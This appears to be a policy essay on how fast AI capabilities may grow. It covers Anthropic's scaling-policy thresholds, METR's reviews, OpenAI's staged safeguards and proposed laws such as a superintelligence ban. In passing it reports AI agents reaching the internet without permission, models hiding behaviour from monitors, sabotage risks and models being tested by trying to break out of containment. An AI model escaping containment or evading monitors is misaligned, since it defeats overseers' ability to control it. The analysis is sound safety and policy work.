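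Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years' growth happens in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold a year.

| Time from the last good test until safeguards work | Margin needed at 9-fold growth a year | Margin needed at 81-fold growth a year |
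| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 9 months | 5.2-fold | 27-fold |
| 12 months | 9-fold | 81-fold |

Doubling the rate of progress squares the margin a company needs. To keep its old margin, the company would have to halve the time the margin covers, by testing more often, installing safeguards faster or both. It could also stop improving its models while it installed the safeguards, so that the margin only had to cover the interval between tests.

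The scheme fails if a model's capabilities jump far enough between tests. If a model gains as much in a week as a hundredfold increase in effective compute would normally bring, a ninefold margin would be too small, even with monthly tests. A test before release would still reveal the jump, so the company could keep the model from the public. But that test might come too late for dangers that begin inside the company, such as theft of the model or sabotage by it.

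Like Google DeepMind's safety plan, the calculation also assumes that ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. If it doesn't, a small increase in compute could carry a model across the whole margin.

### From fixed intervals to risk reports

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, had a three-month testing interval and a sixfold "scaling buffer". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) describes two problems from the policy's first year. First, staff finished one round of tests three days late, using the extra time to get better at drawing out the models' full abilities. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Second, its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because no available technique could confidently predict so far ahead. The company relied on rough predictions instead, and considered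 the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale.

Longer intervals may produce better tests, but they require wider margins. If the buffer refers to effective compute, a sixfold buffer comfortably covers six months of growth at the ninefold rate. If progress were twice as fast, that buffer would run out in just under five months.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around risk reports. It now publishes one every three to six months, and the information about its models can be up to 30 days out of date at publication. It also analyses a model separately when it releases one significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These extra analyses, unlike the scheduled reports, should become more frequent if progress speeds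 up. Faster progress would still make the 30-day delays matter more. Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

Margins also require tests that are hard enough to show where a model's abilities end. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June 2026, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model was probably a roughly on-trend advance and could not yet fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A little extra information from Anthropic supported this. The judgement is reasonable if progress is smooth, but the tests could not show whether the model was slightly or far above the trend. The evaluators therefore had to rely partly on the trend, even though a safety margin is supposed to protect people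 when the trend fails.

### A threshold for acceleration itself

Most of Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can do, but its threshold for automated research also covers how fast AI is improving. The rest of the policy depends on this threshold, because Anthropic expects that faster AI research alone could make the other threats develop very quickly. A company that crosses it has moved from the table's middle column to its right-hand column, and all the company's other margins may be too narrow.

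Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
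- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

In April 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold because readers could have taken the earlier text to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier.

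At the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't promise to follow them if other developers don't.

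These plans do not include an automatic pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic said it changed the policy because if one company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic can still pause, but if it keeps improving its models while it adds safeguards, its margins have to cover the time spent adding them as well as the interval between tests.

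Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This promise would matter most after a jump that put Anthropic far ahead. In fast continuous development, rivals are usually close behind, so the promise would seldom apply.

### How Anthropic came to meet it

In May 2026, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but it did not think Anthropic's report had shown this. According to the review, Opus 4.6 was too capable for Anthropic's tests, so the company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted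 the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Considering only full automation means treating the danger as if it arrived all at once. If AI takes over research gradually, as the fast continuous view predicts, much of the acceleration could come while people were still doing essential work.

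In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic did discuss acceleration, telling the public that leading indicators showed progress speeding up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

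No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of a doubling was so rough that its team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A company near the threshold can therefore defend saying either that it has crossed it or that it hasn't.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is a warning level, which should lie well below the point of danger. The delay of nearly four months between 15 July and the review is more worrying, because at the doubled pace in Anthropic's example,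 effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time, using up most of a sixfold buffer.

While preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, Anthropic revised its position in successive versions of its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares them. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment a few days later that Anthropic had already met it.

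Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, stated that the company had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements can both be true because the earlier one is about a single model, while the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

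Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision. The scheme had, as it should, given a warning before anyone identified a catastrophic danger, but nobody outside the company could tell how much time was left.

### OpenAI's safeguards by stage

In November 2026, OpenAI announced measures that depend less on predicting how AI capabilities will grow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI introduced these measures after a research model gained limited internet access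 in September, which led the company to pause training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

A fast halt is useful whether capabilities grow gradually or suddenly. Even if a model's capability doubled every day, it would rise by only about 0.03 percent in 35 seconds. But someone has to notice that something is wrong before ordering a halt, and that could take much longer if the model hides its behaviour. OpenAI partly avoids this delay by stopping work automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

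Reviewing a model before internal use also closes a gap in Anthropic's policy, which allows the company to publish its analysis up to 30 days after finding that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks. A company that reviews models first doesn't have to predict how capable the next one will be, as long as the review can reveal what the model can do.

OpenAI's approach still needs a margin, because the barriers must be strong enough to contain each new model. The company tests them by having its strongest models continually try to break out. Their failure is good evidence that the barriers will hold the next model if it is only slightly better, but much weaker evidence if there is a jump in capability. Yudkowsky would expect a superintelligence to defeat the barriers anyway.

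OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

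A safety case for continuing a training run has to cover the model that the rest of the run will produce, so it includes a forecast. The company can make that forecast easier by stopping to check more often, since it has to predict much less if it reviews the case after every 10 percent increase in training compute than after every tenfold increase. However, the model's capabilities could still jump between checks, even if the checks are frequent.

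### Acting on observations or forecasts

A company can act when it observes faster progress or when it expects it. Waiting to observe it can take too long, because benchmarks measure the results of past research. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year when the pace doubles, and the company can't rule out noise until the index is five points above the old trend. That takes four months. If training and testing each model adds two months, the company learns about the doubling six months late. At the 81-fold rate, effective compute would have grown ninefold by then.

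METR recommended in May that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which can change before benchmark scores do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some examples. In one, researchers took 129 moments when a person had led a research session astray and had models propose the next step. Another model, given each session's outcome, rated the AI's suggestion above the person's choice in 51 percent of cases for November 2025's best model and 64 percent for April 2026's. This may be an early sign of better research judgement, but nobody knows how to convert it into a rate of progress. Other indicators are easier to misread. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

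Forecasts can give more warning, but they can be wrong, and a company can manipulate them. It could predict slower progress to avoid extra safeguards, or faster progress to impress investors. There is no evidence that Anthropic did either, but outsiders have no good way to check. Anthropic's redactions also covered its forecasts for future models, so METR could not share them.

Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" sensibly makes either kind of evidence enough, so a company that fails to forecast an acceleration can still detect it in its results. But "expect" doesn't specify a probability or a date. Anthropic could say it expects a doubling when it considers one 10 percent likely within a year, or wait until it is 90 percent sure.

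The probability at which a company should add safeguards depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If adding them late would do ten times as much harm as adding them unnecessarily, the company should act once the probability of needing them passes 1/11, or about 9 percent. Waiting until a doubling is more likely than not would then be far too slow.

Companies could make forecasts harder to manipulate by choosing this probability in advance and giving their forecasts to an outside reviewer every few months. The reviewer could keep the details secret, compare each forecast with what happened and publish how accurate the forecasts were. This would work best if progress were smooth enough to allow several rounds of forecasts before the danger arrived. If a jump came first, the reviewer would have few past forecasts by which to judge the company.

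## Choosing public policy when the curve is unknown

Governments face the same uncertainty as AI companies, but they know less about unreleased models and usually take longer to act. In *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists observes that views about where AI is heading influence which risks and remedies policymakers prioritize, often without anyone saying so. Two groups of researchers have stated their assumptions openly and recommend quite different policies.

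### Two programmes

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that AI systems that automate AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Alan Chan was the lead author, and the others included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, and a co-founder of Anthropic. All wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan reports in *The window for action may close* (2026).

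According to GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* recommends that governments be able to see what is happening inside AI companies. Auditors would work inside the companies, which would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. The paper also recommends that governments develop ways to slow AI progress, such as a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, the power to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements with the tools to verify them. It calls for emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological incidents, mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over an AI system.

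Chan and colleagues think this is urgent because AI is taking over AI research so quickly. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent in the five months to August 2026. Chan and colleagues think a shortage of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs, among other things, could prevent an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). But they argue that governments have to prepare beforehand, because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

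Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades, argue that protecting people against one future can make the other more dangerous. If superintelligence is coming, it may be safer for only a few organisations to have powerful AI, since governments can watch them closely. If AI is a normal technology, that concentration of power is itself a serious danger, and defenders benefit from wide access. They doubt that a compromise between these policies would work.

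They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong, and that people with very different values can accept. One of their main goals is to reduce uncertainty. Governments could fund research on how criminals actually use AI, about which little is known, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help policymakers decide. When comparing policies, governments could count the evidence each would produce as one of its benefits.

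Narayanan and Kapoor's other main goal is resilience. They call most of their resilience proposals "no regret" policies because these would help however AI developed. The exceptions are measures such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these too, but cautiously, while preparing to change course.

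### Why drastic controls might backfire

A government intervention can restrict people because of harm that has not yet happened, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedures. The more of these things it does, the more extraordinary Kapoor and Narayanan consider it, and the stronger the justification it needs.

They mainly argue against nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. Nonproliferation partly worked for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so rivals can catch up within months. To keep the policy working, a government would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps even on researchers' movements.

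Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that such limits create new weaknesses. If many products depended on the same few models, a flaw in one model would affect all of them, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Only the staff of a few companies would have the access needed for safety research. A single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat the policy in a society that had neglected its other defences.

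Kapoor and Narayanan give encryption software as an example of overreach. The American government restricted its export, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later government decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

These arguments are strongest against permanent restrictions during gradual development. If progress is fast, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. In the earlier warning-time example, safeguards were 4.8 months late on the fast continuous curve, so a five-month delay would have given people enough time to finish them. The encryption example shows that governments can reverse a mistaken restriction, whereas nobody may be able to reverse the loss of control over a superintelligence. But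 a delay helps only if people use it to build safeguards, so nonproliferation can't replace resilience on any curve.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is hard for governments. It requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies without any of these. This makes drastic measures tempting, but it also weakens the case for relying on resilience, because a government that takes ten years to protect its hospitals during gradual development will not manage it in one year if AI development speeds up.

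### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The clearest example of a law designed for a sudden advance is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems better than humans at most cognitive tasks, and the other systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

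The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which a summary of the bill defines as systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar also proposed a "corporate death penalty" and international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

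Sanders and Casar support their proposed ban with a reported incident as well as predictions. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover this. If capabilities had been doubling every day, they would have increased about 16,000-fold in two weeks.

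To act before a sudden advance, a law has to identify systems that might lead to one. The bill would therefore ban any system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) objects that the sponsors have said today's models can automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use.

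Better drafting could solve only part of this problem, because the early stages of an explosion might look like ordinary progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see researchers' use of AI as the start of a feedback loop, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. If lawmakers wait for these observers to agree, they may act too late, but if they act sooner, they may ban ordinary productivity tools.

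The limit of 10²⁵ operations has a different weakness, because the pause would cover less and less of the dangerous work as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a company could match a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today with about 1.1 × 10²⁴. If an intelligence explosion made software a thousand times as efficient, the company would need only 10²² operations. The pause would therefore lose its effect fastest during an explosion. The bans on superintelligence and on precursor traits don't have this gap, but to enforce them, the government would have to find and test systems far below the limit.

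Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract Republican votes. This would do less harm than the existing bill if development proved gradual, since most uses of AI would remain legal. But it would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that the existing bill uses once without defining, according to *Reason*.

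### How each policy performs

The table compares the main policies, assuming that governments carry them out competently.

| Policy | Gradual development | Fast continuous development | A jump | Harm from choosing wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from AI companies, and auditors inside them | Modest benefit at modest cost | Early warning of acceleration | Possibly no warning | False reassurance before a jump |
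| Better defences for hospitals, power grids and laboratories | Prevents much ordinary harm | Helps if ready in time | Helps against criminals, but little against a superintelligence | Money spent on the wrong dangers |
| Emergency plans | Useful in ordinary crises | Saves time when decisions come quickly | Useful only if people still control events | Some wasted preparation |
| Open models and more competition | Spreads power and helps defenders | Helps attackers as well | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Permanent loss of control over who has it |
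| Licences limiting who can build powerful AI | Concentrates power | Buys some months | Fewer projects that could cause one | Lasting concentration of power |
| A speed limit | Rarely applies | Lengthens the warning time | Probably too slow to stop it | Delay after a false alarm |
| An immediate pause and ban | Large losses for little safety | Buys time at a high price | May be the only protection, if everyone obeys | Lost medicines and economic growth |

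Reporting, stronger defences and emergency plans do some good on most curves and little harm on any. Choosing between open models and restrictions is hardest, because the curves on which one does the most good are those on which the other does the most harm.

A speed limit suits fast continuous development best, but it would be hard to enforce. If the limit were twice the earlier pace, even METR's long inspection of Anthropic could not have shown whether the company was complying, because METR's range included paces above and below the limit.

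### A rule for restrictions, and its limits

Suppose a restriction costs society C if development is gradual and prevents a loss of L if there is a sudden advance. Let p be the probability of a sudden advance. The expected benefit is then pL and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. The restriction is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C/(C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. A government could think a sudden advance very unlikely and still have good reason to restrict AI. Anna, who gave a jump a 5 percent chance in the earlier example, would barely support the restriction. If a narrower law halved C and prevented the same loss, the threshold would fall to about 2.4 percent.

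This calculation assumes that the restriction works. If it works only a quarter of the time, it prevents an average loss of 5, and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17 percent. Ben, who gave a jump a 30 percent chance, would still support it, but Anna would not. A restriction can also make a sudden advance more dangerous, perhaps by driving research to less careful countries. If it were as likely to add a loss of 20 as to prevent one, it would prevent no loss on average and would not be justified however likely a jump was.

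People also disagree about L. If C stays at 1, the threshold is 33 percent when L is 2 and 0.1 percent when L is 1,000. Two governments that agree a sudden advance has a 5 percent chance could therefore reach opposite decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI risk. Insurers can count past car accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds exactly, but forecasters have no similar past events to count and no precise model of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no way to quantify the harm of violating the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

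They are right that the numbers are mostly personal judgements. However, a government that declines to restrict AI is also acting on a judgement that the danger is too small or the restriction too burdensome. Preferring robust policies avoids the problem for measures that help on every curve, but it can't settle whether to adopt a policy that prevents a catastrophe on one curve and does harm on another.

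The rule can't guide policy when the possible loss is enormous. If someone considers extinction a billion times as bad as a restriction, the threshold is about one in a billion, and nobody can show that the probability is lower than that. But the same reasoning could justify the opposite policy, because there may be a one-in-a-billion chance that a ban would lead to a permanent world dictatorship, or would block the AI that could have prevented a deadly pandemic. Governments should therefore give little weight to a probability unless some evidence supports it, such as measurements of how fast AI research is accelerating.

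The rule also compares a restriction only with doing nothing. A government could instead prepare to halt AI research and do so only after a warning. Suppose the preparation costs 0.1 and, if development is gradual, there is a 10 percent chance of a false alarm that costs 1. The expected cost under gradual development is then 0.2. If a warning would come in time for 80 percent of sudden advances, the policy prevents an average loss of 16, and its threshold is about 1.2 percent. If a warning would come in time for only 10 percent, the policy prevents an average loss of 2, and its threshold is about 9 percent, nearly twice the threshold for restricting AI immediately.

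Anyone who expects fast, continuous progress has good reason to build the ability to halt AI research but wait to use it. The reason for waiting is much weaker for someone who expects a jump without warning.

### Ordinary rules with a plan for extreme cases

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes preparing for both gradual and sudden AI development. The paper compares AI's irreversible risks to those of nuclear technology, its effects on work to those of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread to that of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. Makrehchi finds no true singularity in history, because people eventually developed institutions that could govern even the most disruptive changes.

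For most uses of AI, such as coding assistants and customer service, he therefore recommends familiar tools like technical standards, audits and legal liability. For extreme cases, he wants a "tail-risk playbook" with capability thresholds, independent audits, staged releases, ways to shut systems down and international coordination. Companies already set their own capability thresholds, but his proposal would make such thresholds part of public policy.

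Makrehchi suggests five tests for whether AI is still developing normally:

- Simple trends still predict how well new models perform.
- AI systems are not substantially improving their own training or use without human oversight.
- Audits and incident reports still reduce harm.
- Computing power, energy and data still limit progress.
- Workers, schools and courts adapt within years, instead of being overwhelmed within months.

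The tests cover both the laboratory and society, so a government would not have to rely on benchmarks alone. According to METR, AI has sped up research at Anthropic but people still do the most important work, so the second test does not yet indicate a break.

But several of the tests would fail only after the damage had begun. If AI overwhelmed the courts within months, for example, it would be too late to start writing the playbook. Makrehchi also doesn't give numerical thresholds for failing a test or say who would decide. Legislators could set both in advance, perhaps by giving an independent body the power to require tighter controls if any two tests failed.

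Makrehchi warns that traditional treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads like software, which makes international coordination the least certain part of his plan. Chan and colleagues offer a partial solution by proposing to develop tools for verifying an agreement before anyone needs the agreement.

### Where the programmes overlap

Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that people on both sides support. Their 2025 essay adds early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Chan and colleagues propose several similar measures, including sharing incident information internationally, though their proposal for permanent auditors inside companies would go further than most transparency rules.

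Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reached a similar position after examining a call by AI company employees to slow AI progress. They found it unclear how much automated research would accelerate AI or how severe the risks would be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they still consider some preparation justified.

Chan and colleagues mostly want evidence about what happens inside companies before a model's release, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly interested in how people use it afterwards. A government could require reports on both. It might publish the share of AI research done by AI and the number of successful attacks on organisations that followed good security practice. Each side should say in advance which figures would change its mind, since otherwise both could read the same report as support for their existing views.

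Such reports would not remove the main objections. Narayanan and Kapoor's principles count against a ban or speed limit based on a danger that many reasonable people doubt, but are more flexible about milder measures. Narayanan and Kapoor regard American chip export controls as modest, and think voluntary testing of models before release could give defenders more time.

People who expect rapid self-improvement object that resilience focuses on human attackers when the greater threat is a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project argues that self-improving AI would soon invalidate Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do. Better email filters and screening of DNA orders would stop many criminals, but a superintelligence might get around them.

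*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives even people who hold this view a reason to support broader preparation. It argues that solving alignment would not let humanity leave every other problem to superintelligent AI, because some decisions, such as who may control the most powerful systems, might have to be made before such AI could help.

Open models remain the hardest issue. Narayanan and Kapoor would encourage them for now and change course if AI developed differently than they expect. But a government can change course only for future models, because it can't recall one that people around the world have already downloaded. Testing each model before its open release would reduce this risk, as long as testers could find its dangerous abilities.
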